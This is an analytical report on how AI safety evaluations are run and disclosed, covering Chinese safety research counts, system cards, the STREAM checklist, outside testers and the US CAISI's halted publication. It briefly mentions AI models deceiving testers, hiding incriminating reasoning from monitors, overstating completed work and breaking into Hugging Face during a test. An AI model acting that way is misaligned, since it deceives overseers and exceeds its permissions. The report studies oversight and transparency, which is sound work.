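Joint papers also complicate rankings by country. If a compiler credits every country on a paper, a joint Chinese and American paper counts once for each, but if the compiler credits only the lead author's country, it counts for just one of them. Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026), a news report on an index of AI research, puts collaborations between institutions at about 60% of AI papers and international ones at 29.9%, so the crediting method could noticeably change a ranking.

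The same index finds that AI research in mainland China relies mainly on universities and public institutes, while company research is more common in the United States. The index covers all AI research, so safety research may differ. If safety research follows the same pattern, a count that misses unpublished company work would leave out a larger share of American research than of Chinese research. A count of papers would also miss unpublished government testing in both countries, which would further complicate the comparison.

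A compiler can also count evaluations by the model's country instead of the author's. Tsinghua's test of GPT-4V would then count as American instead of Chinese. Reuel and colleagues found that American models received the most third-party evaluation, followed by Chinese ones. They think this is mainly because those models are popular, although developers of closed models rarely publish usage figures that would confirm it. A country's models can attract a lot of published testing even if its own researchers and companies publish very little.

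### What companies hold back

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people at for-profit and nonprofit developers about why they report so little on social impacts. One at a for-profit company said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that the environment had become a touchy subject, so companies "just don't report anything". That is closer to outcome bias, because the companies expect the numbers to look bad. Others gave more ordinary reasons, including a shortage of staff and a lack of good tests. Ten interviews can't show how common each reason is, but they suggest that developers report little for several reasons, and that some results are missing because nobody ran the test.

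Developers' reports have also become less detailed over time. According to Reuel and colleagues, Meta reported its bias tests well for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Google's and Anthropic's reporting declined similarly. Meta already knew how to report such tests, so lack of expertise is a weak explanation for the decline in its reporting.

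The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The firm could match a published safety result to a specific model in 31 cases (3.6%), and only nine of those results were available at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models. For the other 13, the company disclosed something, but not a result for that particular model.

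This 3.6% is not strictly a publication rate, because nobody knows how many of the 857 models the companies tested. The number is presumably somewhere between 31, which would mean they published every result, and all 857, which would mean they kept nearly all the results private. SemiAnalysis accepts that companies could have run private tests. Counting by release may also be a little unfair to a company that tests one main model carefully and then releases several variants of it.

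Company attitudes may explain some of the shortage of papers. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of China's main AI conference, says that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority. A team whose task is to satisfy a regulator can finish it without writing anything for other researchers. Its tests would then be missing from a database of papers, whatever their quality.

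### The case for literature maps

These maps are incomplete but still useful, because their compilers publish their rules and data so other people can check the work. Someone who thinks Concordia's three-paper threshold is too strict can apply a lower one to the same papers. Reuel and colleagues released their dataset and had two people independently score 390 items to see how often they agreed. Readers can't check an expert's impression that "China does little safety work" in the same way.

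Incomplete counts are also useful as minimums. If its entries are correct, Concordia's database shows that at least 40 Chinese safety evaluations existed by the end of 2024. Trends can also be informative, even when the totals are far too low, as long as the rules and the habit of publishing stay the same. Either can change, as the shrinking list of groups in May 2024 shows.

The compilers are often more careful than the people who quote them. Concordia explained why its list had shrunk and said that its measures of researchers' standing were incomplete and out of date. Its review of 2024 covered companies' public commitments instead of their internal safety practices because Concordia could not see enough of those practices. The SemiAnalysis finding came with the caveat about private tests, which China Economic Review repeated only in the last sentence of its article, so people who quote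 just the headline figure will leave it out.

Gaps in public sources matter more for some purposes than for others. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, uses open sources to identify Chinese government-linked institutions that do similar work to the American and British testing institutes. It is meant to help those institutes decide whom to talk to in China. An institution that publishes nothing about its testing may be missing from the list, but it would probably be a difficult partner anyway. Leaving it out would be a serious problem in an estimate of how much testing the Chinese state does.

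## What AI companies test and what they report

Reuel and colleagues could score only what developers published, not the testing behind it. Developers start testing a model long before they publish a report on it, and much of what their staff learn in that time stays inside the company.

### From the first snapshot to release

As a model trains, engineers save copies of it, called snapshots, and safety staff test some of them. Anthropic describes this fairly clearly in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model that it announced on September 1. The company generally tests several snapshots for catastrophic risks. It then judges the model on the version it plans to release and on the trend in the earlier results. Most of the scores it publishes come from the final snapshots. The biology chapter compares the new model with its predecessors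 but has no chart of how the scores changed during training, so readers cannot check the trend themselves.

If an early version of a model lied to testers and later training appeared to remove the habit, a model card about the final version could omit the episode without saying anything false. The omission would matter because the training may have taught the model to hide the habit rather than drop it.

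A company's staff usually start using a new model before customers do, and some testing now happens before staff get access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports new alignment tests that can block a model from internal use, followed by a period of restricted use. OpenAI had tightened its controls after its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test in July. But its account of internal deployment is three paragraphs long, with no scores from the new tests and no count of the jobs OpenAI paused because they did not meet the new rules.

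Some outside testers think training and internal testing deserve more attention than the launch. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, who argues that a capable misaligned model will already cause harm during these stages. If he is right, the public has the least information about the stages that are becoming the most dangerous.

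Outsiders learn least about abandoned models, because companies publish system cards when they release a model. Anthropic also publishes separate risk reports covering all its models at a given date, including those only staff use, but a model it abandoned in March would probably not appear in a July report. That model's test results could be very informative if the company abandoned it because it was dangerous, but outsiders can't tell whether the reason was danger, high costs or disappointing performance.

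Even for a released model, the public gets scores and summaries rather than raw results. A red-team exercise may produce thousands of pages of conversation, while the model's card might report only a median rating and a paragraph on the model's weaknesses. Readers can check that the rating and the paragraph are consistent with each other, but they can't check either against the conversations.

### Inside a 2026 system card

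Anthropic's September card is more than 200 pages long. Anyone can use Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser restrictions on subjects such as biology, and Anthropic gives it only to vetted users.

For each automated test, the biology chapter gives the score that Anthropic would consider notable and the model's score. On two long virology tasks, the notable score was anything above 0.80, and the model got 0.81 and 0.87. On a set of virology questions that include images, human experts averaged 0.221 and the model scored 0.58. Another test required the model to produce DNA fragments that could get past the screening at gene-synthesis companies. The model met every criterion for one pathogen out of ten, while Anthropic had set its lower level of concern at all ten.

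Anthropic also published the scale experts used to rate the model's help with weapons scenarios. The biologists' median rating was 2 out of 4. Two chemistry experts thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero. Much of this is unflattering, and a company that published only reassuring results would have left it out. Anthropic concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts who can develop a new one.

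That last judgment is harder to check. It rests largely on weaknesses the red teams saw, such as too few new ideas and poor strategic judgment. The red teams generally used an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, which Anthropic had not trained to refuse harmful requests. The company suspects that this version showed the weaknesses more strongly than the released model does, which it says modestly lowers its confidence. An overview a few pages earlier implies, probably through a drafting slip, that every test used the final snapshot, so someone who read only the overview would misunderstand which version the experts had tested.

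Readers can see even less of the evidence on whether the model could automate AI research. Under Anthropic's policy, the model would cross the threshold if it met either of two conditions. One is that it could replace all the company's researchers. The main evidence against this is the staff's daily experience with the model. Anthropic collected examples of the model falling short of a skilled researcher, but describes them only in general terms, saying for instance that the model stated guesses as facts and exaggerated how much of the work was complete. The other condition is a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. To assess this, Anthropic relies on a capability index, whose result it publishes, and on internal measures, many of which it cut from the public version of its August risk report.

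The company is open about some tests that it did not run. It skipped its older automated tests of AI research because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them. It may also skip trials with human participants for models that don't advance the frontier. Disclosing this takes little effort, and readers then know that a result is missing because nobody ran the test.

OpenAI likewise names two tests that it retired because recent models scored too high for the tests to be useful. Its system card also has a dated change log. In the four weeks after launch, OpenAI corrected health scores from a misconfigured test, rewrote parts of its explanation of the alignment tests, and removed a chart to reduce confusion. Quotations from a system card should therefore include the version date as well as the title.

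Cards from leading companies still differ a lot in how much detail they give. In *GPT 5.5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" after reading two of Anthropic's. But length is a crude measure. OpenAI's card for Astra, a later model, includes an unwelcome finding near the top: the model is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning.

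### What a good report would include

One standard for what these documents should contain is STREAM, a checklist that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025 after consulting people in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its first version has 28 criteria in six groups and covers only tests of chemical and biological knowledge that use a fixed set of questions.

The first group covers what danger the test is meant to detect, what score would confirm or rule out that danger, and what a sample question looks like. The second covers the number and type of questions and how people or software graded the answers. The third covers elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and computing power that testers use to get the model's best performance. A developer should also name the exact version it tested and any safeguards that were on. The fourth covers average or maximum scores,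 the uncertainty and the number of runs. The fifth covers a comparison with human experts or an explanation of why there is none.

The sixth group covers the developer's conclusions: what evidence would have led to a different conclusion, how long staff had to interpret the results before launch, and whether staff disagreed. A company could satisfy every other group on the list even if it gave its safety team only two days to read the results.

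Canada's guidance is broader and less exact. ISED addresses anyone who evaluates an AI model, for any risk, and says disclosure should be proportionate to the danger. If a second AI model graded the answers, the evaluator should identify it, give its instructions and explain how much people checked its work. The evaluator should also report when the questions were written, in which languages, and whether most models now score too high for the test to distinguish between them. ISED asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer, which STREAM's summary checklist does not, but ISED's guidance has no equivalent of STREAM's question about what would have changed the conclusion.

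ISED and STREAM both allow sensitive details to be withheld. When test questions are too dangerous to publish, ISED suggests describing how the evaluator built and checked the question set, perhaps with invented examples. STREAM gives credit for withheld details if the developer explains that they are sensitive and an outside body vouches for them.

Neither standard calls for developers to list the tests they ran but left out. A company could meet every criterion for ten published tests and never mention an eleventh. The standards therefore help with vague or flattering descriptions, like those that misled readers of the antidepressant trials, but do little about unreported tests.

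### Three reports against the STREAM checklist

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out between April and June 2025, before the standard existed. They were among the most detailed of their time, so the results probably make the industry's reporting look better than it is.

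For most of the tests, two of the three researchers independently scored each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. All three then met to settle disagreements and sent their judgments to the companies for comment. They had all helped to write STREAM, so they were not neutral about whether its criteria were the right ones, but they published their reasons for each score.

Of the 23 criteria in the final comparison, 16 were at least partly satisfied by at least one report, and eight were fully satisfied by at least one. The reports did much worse on individual tests. The best-described tests in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23 criteria at least partly, and those in the Gemini report met five of 19. OpenAI's report met 11 of 20 for a test on laboratory protocols but only eight of 22 for a set of long questions on biological risk. The companies could therefore improve their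 reports considerably by copying each other. For a virology test, for instance, only Google gave margins of error, but it left out the expert scores that Anthropic and OpenAI included.

No report met the remaining seven criteria. None included a sample question, described elicitation in full, or specified what evidence would have overturned its conclusions.

These omissions can change how readers interpret a result. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see improvement but not judge how worrying it was. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because in one case the experts took a harder version of the test, which makes their scores lower than they would have been on the version Gemini took.

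OpenAI's report gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%, on a virology test with one right answer per question. The test's designers later recommended a harder format, in which the model has to pick every correct answer. In that format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI published its report before this recommendation came out, but someone who relied on the report would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

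Reed and colleagues thought reports in general were becoming more detailed. Anthropic's September 2026 card is consistent with that. It includes expert scores for some tests, the number of attempts for several, and the levels that would have caused concern. But its biology chapter still has no sample question from the virology tests.

### Results before and after safeguards

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should publish results both with safeguards off and with them on, because either set alone can mislead.

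A model that has no dangerous knowledge but answers dangerous questions may be safe to release, but the company has learned that its refusal training does not work and needs to be fixed before it builds a more capable model. A model that has dangerous knowledge but reliably refuses to share it may be safe to offer as an online service. Releasing its parameters would be reckless, because anyone could then train the refusals away. A company should not release a model in any form if it has dangerous knowledge and shares it. The safest model lacks the knowledge and also refuses, since an attacker who gets past the refusals gains little.

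One objection is that a company needs only one good argument for safety, so if a model knows nothing dangerous, its refusal rate does not matter. Bowen and colleagues reply that the refusal rate helps predict how well safeguards will work on later models. This seems right for any developer that expects its next model to be more capable, which probably includes all the leading developers.

A March 2025 review of company reports found few that gave results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did best, with figures for o1 before and after safeguards. Google reported that Gemini 1.5 refused more often than earlier models, but gave no refusal rates. It also gave no results without safeguards, although customers could remove them by retraining the model. Meta covered its tests of Llama 3.1 for chemical and biological weapons in one sentence, which left unclear whether the safeguards had been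 on. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version without defining "low", and did not report how well the finished model refused. DeepSeek's report on V3 contained no safety evaluation.

The researchers also ran a small demonstration on four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated the models' dangerous knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which are so bland that models almost never refuse them. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe.

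OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70% to 75% of the chemistry questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10% to 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1, but answered only 55% and 45% of the questions correctly. A report on knowledge alone would have made the two OpenAI models look equally risky, while o1 would have looked about the same as Claude and Gemini if only refusals had been reported.

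With 39 requests, the margin of error on GPT-4o's figure is about 16 percentage points either way. Its gap from the others is probably real, but small differences among the other three are not meaningful. The verdicts also depend on the chosen limit. With a limit of 60% on the chemistry questions, both OpenAI models count as having dangerous knowledge, but with a limit of 80%, none of the four does. The figures can serve only as an illustration, which is how Bowen and colleagues present them.

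By September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were reporting more of this, though their terms were still confusing. Anthropic used its helpful-only version for much of the weapons testing and separately tested how well its safeguards resist attack. But its card describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards" in one place and "more permissive safeguards" in another, and even the helpful-only version occasionally refused. OpenAI ran many of its safety tests "without system-level safeguards", meaning that it switched off only the outer protections, such as filters, while the model kept its training to refuse. A careless reader could easily assume the model was unprotected and mistake its refusal rates for evidence about what it knows.

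### Reporting on social impacts

Both of those studies deal mainly with weapons. The social-impact audit by Reuel and colleagues ranks the companies' disclosure differently. On its scale from 0 to 3, Google averaged 1.30 and Meta 1.18, well ahead of OpenAI at 0.74 and Anthropic at 0.51. DeepSeek, which Bowen and colleagues reviewed so poorly, averaged 0.77. Anthropic's long chapters on biological weapons did not count toward its average because the audit did not score that subject. A ranking of companies by openness therefore depends heavily on which risks it includes.

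The study adjusted for differences such as the year and the type of developer. Depending on the subject, the odds of a more detailed account were still roughly nine to a hundred times higher when outsiders wrote about a model than when its developer did.

Reporting on environmental costs declined most sharply. Four models released in the third quarter of 2022 averaged 2.25 on this subject, and 11 released in the third quarter of 2025 averaged 0.18. These samples are small and the mix of developers changed in between, but the researchers found declines within individual companies too. Only about 8% of developers' reports mentioned the people who label data and moderate content. Outsiders can't easily supply this information, since only the developer knows whom it hired and on what terms.

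The ten interviews that accompanied the audit help explain the pattern. Developers reported most consistently on harmful content. One interviewee said that companies worry about their reputations, and that toxic output fits into their existing ways of managing such risks while bias does not. An interviewee at a for-profit developer said bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another, at a nonprofit, cited a lack of research staff. Few interviewees came from outside Europe and North America, so the reasons may differ elsewhere.

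### Hired testers and their contracts

Outside testers could fill some of these gaps, but developers sometimes have a say in what they publish. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on GPT-5, whereas Concordia AI could publish its report on DeepSeek's model without DeepSeek's approval. Most of these contracts are confidential, so outsiders can't tell which arrangement is more common.

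A few developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, have published details of particular outside evaluations that are not in their system cards. According to Brundage and colleagues, Google DeepMind often mentions outside testing without naming the testers, and it is unclear whether those testers are allowed to discuss the work. Readers cannot ask an unnamed tester what a card's summary left out.

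Developers' summaries can also be wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, described findings by Eleos AI Research, a group that studies AI welfare. Anthropic corrected the description the next day to match the latest version of the group's report. This looks like an honest mix-up over drafts, and Anthropic recorded it openly, but readers with only the card could not have spotted the error.

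Short deadlines, restricted access and high costs limit what testers can find. According to Axios, some now get days with a model instead of weeks, and several may have to share one connection with a usage cap. Harder tests are also expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, described a request to build one around undisclosed software flaws. Information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Finding no serious problem in three days on a shared connection is much weaker evidence than finding none in a month of unrestricted work, so a card should state how much time and access the tester had.

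Outside evaluators of AI get their money partly from philanthropy and partly from the AI companies. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, as a warning. Its auditor was earning $25 million from the audit and another $27 million from consulting for Enron. They discuss payment by insurers, regulators or an industry levy, but recommend none of these because there is little evidence on how well they work.

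Changing who funds testers would solve only part of the problem, because even those funded entirely by grants need the developer's permission to examine the next model. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side".

This evidence warrants some caution because Brundage and colleagues relied partly on their own experience where they could find no published sources, and several of them work for organizations that would benefit if companies had to commission more audits. Their account fits the few contract terms that have become public, but those terms may not be representative.

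### Which reasons for withholding hold up

A company may want to hide how it ran a test, what the test found, or that it ran the test at all. Most of the usual reasons for secrecy apply much better to hiding the method than to hiding the results or the test's existence.

Evaluators need to protect some parts of a method, such as dangerous questions and material that could leak into a later model's training data. ISED thinks they may have to withhold a large share of a test to prevent such leaks. The prompts and software used to elicit a model's best performance may also be valuable to rivals or useful to attackers. These are good reasons to withhold the questions and techniques, but poor reasons to withhold the number of questions, the scoring method or the experts' scores. Reed and colleagues suggest printing one question with the pathogen's name removed, as OpenAI has done before, and letting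 an outside body inspect the elicitation details and vouch for them.

Limited staff time is a weak excuse for leaving out facts that an employee could copy from the benchmark's paper, though it is a fair excuse for a small developer that would have to design a new test.

Withholding results is harder to defend. A model's score on a virology exam, for example, does not teach anyone virology. If testers find a working attack on a safeguard, news of it could help criminals until the company fixes the weakness, but that justifies delaying publication, not withholding the result permanently. Commercial secrecy is a better argument in a few cases. For example, competitors could probably learn something about how fast Anthropic is moving from its measures of how much AI speeds up its own research.

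Bowen and colleagues propose a compromise for sensitive results. The company would tell the public only whether the model had crossed a stated threshold, and would give the full results to a government institute, which would write a public summary. But a model one point below the threshold would get the same public verdict as a model 40 points below it. Adding the margin of error, or saying that the result was close, would fix much of this problem without revealing the score.

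Lawyers also worry that a published finding of danger shows the company knew about it. This gives companies the most reason to hide the results the public most needs. Reuel and colleagues suggest legal protection for developers that report in good faith. That might well increase disclosure, but if drafted too broadly, it could also weaken the claims of people harmed by the product. Fear of embarrassment also discourages disclosure and explains some of the silence about environmental impacts, but it doesn't justify that silence.

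Companies almost never have a good reason to hide that a test took place. Saying that a company tested whether a model could help with nerve agents reveals no question, technique or score. The main exception is a test of an unannounced model, because disclosing the test would reveal that the model exists. This reason normally ends when the model launches, though an abandoned model might never be announced. Disclosure also carries legal risk, since a record of the test shows that the company had considered the danger.

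The best argument for secrecy at this level is that a duty to disclose could lead companies to test less. If companies had to publish an entry for every test and then face questions about the result, managers might avoid the tests most likely to go badly. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that companies run evaluations partly to make "an informed decision based on their risk tolerance", and the public would be worse off if fear of publicity left companies less informed. Rules that require particular tests would stop companies from skipping tests for dangers regulators already know about, but would not protect the exploratory work in which staff look for new ones.

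## United States government testing

US government testing of AI models largely depends on companies agreeing to it. CAISI, the Commerce Department's model-testing unit, has voluntary agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. CAISI therefore has access to models that hardly anyone else outside the companies can test, but since the end of 2024 it has not published a report devoted to any of them.

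### How CAISI tests a model

Developers give CAISI access to a model before release, and CAISI can continue testing it afterwards. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the testing. It is therefore normal for CAISI to say nothing publicly about a model, and outsiders cannot infer from this how the model performed.

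Specialists from other agencies who take part in the testing also give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. NIST did not say how many tests have taken place in classified settings.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese model, gives a rare look at how CAISI tests models with reduced safeguards. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with three American models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It measured the American models' capabilities using versions with only the outer protections turned off, as OpenAI did in many of its own safety tests. These versions could still refuse requests, so their scores may understate what the models could do with all safeguards removed. To measure how well the safeguards worked, CAISI used the versions that ordinary customers get.

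One of the tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code on the victim's machine. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available credit and Mythos Preview earned 57.2%.

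CAISI uses item response theory, a method developed for human exams, to combine results from many tests. The method gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. Under this method, the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so a model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. CAISI rescales the abilities so that an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI gave that model 800 points and GPT-5.5 1,260. That gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks on which DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance. A single score doesn't show whether a model's abilities are uneven, such as when it is strong at mathematics and weak at hacking.

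### Eight reports and more than 40 evaluations

NIST said in its statement of May 5, 2026, that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. CAISI and its predecessor have published eight assessments that name the model, five of them before that date.

| Published | Model | Developer | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), with Britain | Anthropic | US |
| December 2024 | o1, with Britain | OpenAI | US |
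| September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | DeepSeek | China |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | China |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | China |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | China |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, with Britain | Moonshot AI | China |
| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China |

NIST's list of CAISI updates omits the Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation, which has its own page on the same website, so a count of evaluations based on that list would be too low.

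The five published reports may not all count toward NIST's total of more than 40 evaluations. NIST gave that total while describing the agreements with developers, and neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot has an agreement. If the total covers only tests under the agreements, only the two reports from 2024 count, and fewer than one in 20 evaluations have been published. If it covers everything CAISI has tested, the share is at most about one in eight. NIST also did not say what counts as an evaluation. If testing one model for cyber, biological and chemical risks counts as three, 40 evaluations might cover only about 14 models.

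The total is also out of date. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists American models that the government reviewed or received in the following months, including Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber. None of these has a published CAISI assessment, though other agencies may have done some of the reviews.

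The eight reports also differ in how relevant they are to safety. The DeepSeek V4 Pro report covers nine benchmarks, one of them on hacking, and compares prices. The Kimi K2 Thinking report covers hacking, programming, science, mathematics, censorship and download figures. The GLM-5.2 report covers safeguards, but its biology test measures only whether the model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail. CAISI did not check whether the answers were right, so the report provides little evidence about whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

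### American models as comparators

All six assessments since September 2025 are about Chinese models, so someone who knew only these reports might conclude that the US government tests only foreign models. The institute had published tests of two American models in 2024, well before its first DeepSeek report, but Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, a news report on the May agreements, describes CAISI as having examined DeepSeek "prior to evaluating U.S.-based AI models".

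American models appear in the newer reports as the standard against which CAISI measures the Chinese ones. In the GLM-5.2 report, for example, GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on a set of hacking puzzles by 70.5% to 65.6%, while Mythos Preview did better on ExploitBench. These are useful results from a tester that does not sell either model. But CAISI chose the tests to compare a Chinese model with American ones, and it does not say in the report whether the American models were safe to release.

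Later that month CAISI gave less detail about individual American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", which the text does not name, averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best models did so in six and seven. The simulated network had no defenders, so even a complete success would not show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

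The joint report also gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench. Less than a week earlier, CAISI had published a score of 21.4%. CAISI did not explain the difference, which may come from a change in the test setup. The difference doesn't affect the ranking, but outsiders could notice it only because CAISI had published both figures.

Published government tests can also correct a developer's claims. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. On CAISI's tests, it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. Two of the tests used non-public questions. CAISI could presumably check American companies' claims in the same way, but there is no comparable public report on a recent American model.

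CAISI may focus on China partly because it doesn't need permission to test an open-weight model and publish the result. This can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI also has an open-weight model, gpt-oss, which CAISI tested for comparison with Kimi K2 Thinking but has not assessed separately. Another likely reason is that part of CAISI's job is to track how the United States is doing in its AI competition with China.

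That job could also create outcome bias, since an American agency has a reason to publish unflattering results about Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the announcement of the first report in the series, fits this expectation, but the later reports fit it less well. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a similar American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also found that none of the publicly available attacks it tried could hijack GLM-5.2 when it was working as an agent. CAISI seems to choose what to publish more by the model's country than by the result, though nobody outside the agency knows whether it has tested other Chinese models and kept the results private.

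### Executive Order 14409 and the halt to publication

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave intelligence and security officials a larger role in testing. The order puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. These agencies also set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

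The same agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for working with developers. Under it, a company can ask whether a model it is building is covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". That release may come well before the public one, though news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory license or permit.

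The order gives NIST only a consulting role and does not mention CAISI or forbid CAISI from publishing anything. It classifies the testing of cyber capabilities, but not testing related to biology, chemistry or a model's own tendencies.

A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story, which relied on unnamed sources. Those sources said the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was among the officials behind the instruction, and linked it to growing concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing and share its findings within the government. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the pause,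 but told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

On June 26, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd supported the NSA's involvement and accepted that adversaries might steal or tamper with American technology, but he asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help other researchers. CAISI's work on DeepSeek had also warned businesses about security weaknesses in Chinese models they might otherwise have used. Budd's request therefore covered reports that suited the administration's China policy as well as any on American companies.

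CAISI also lost its director in July, when Chris Fall, who had announced the new agreements in May, resigned (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

### The unreleased framework

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The executive order classified the benchmarking, but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

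Officials went through the framework with companies the next day. Forlini's sources said attendees included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the administration planned to show the details only to companies taking part. Outsiders would not learn the confidentiality rules for government testers, or which partners might get a model early. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

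By September a coalition from the left and the right was asking for the framework to be published. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favors the large companies that have read the rules, since open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. However, the August meeting discussed open-source models and included Nvidia, whose chief executive supports them. Still, a small developer that was not invited would have had trouble preparing for a review whose terms it had never seen. CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10.

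The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project tried to get the documents through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, subject to exemptions. It sued, and in September it reached an agreement with the administration. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported around the start of November that the administration had nevertheless declined to produce key documents. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads, sent the refusal in a letter.

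*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, reported on November 8 that the testing center CAISI, now called CAISSI, had no permanent leader and had "stopped publishing its research". Two former officials said the administration had recently asked the center's managers to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others thought the closer connection might bring the center more attention and money. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. That could delay some reports, but it doesn't explain why the center would publish on Chinese models and not on American ones.

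### Whether CAISI stopped publishing

The Associated Press's statement is too broad if taken literally. CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 assessment on July 8 and released it on July 17, more than a month after the reported pause (CAISI, 2026). The joint report on Kimi K3 followed on July 23. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis by Anthropic (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17 and found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

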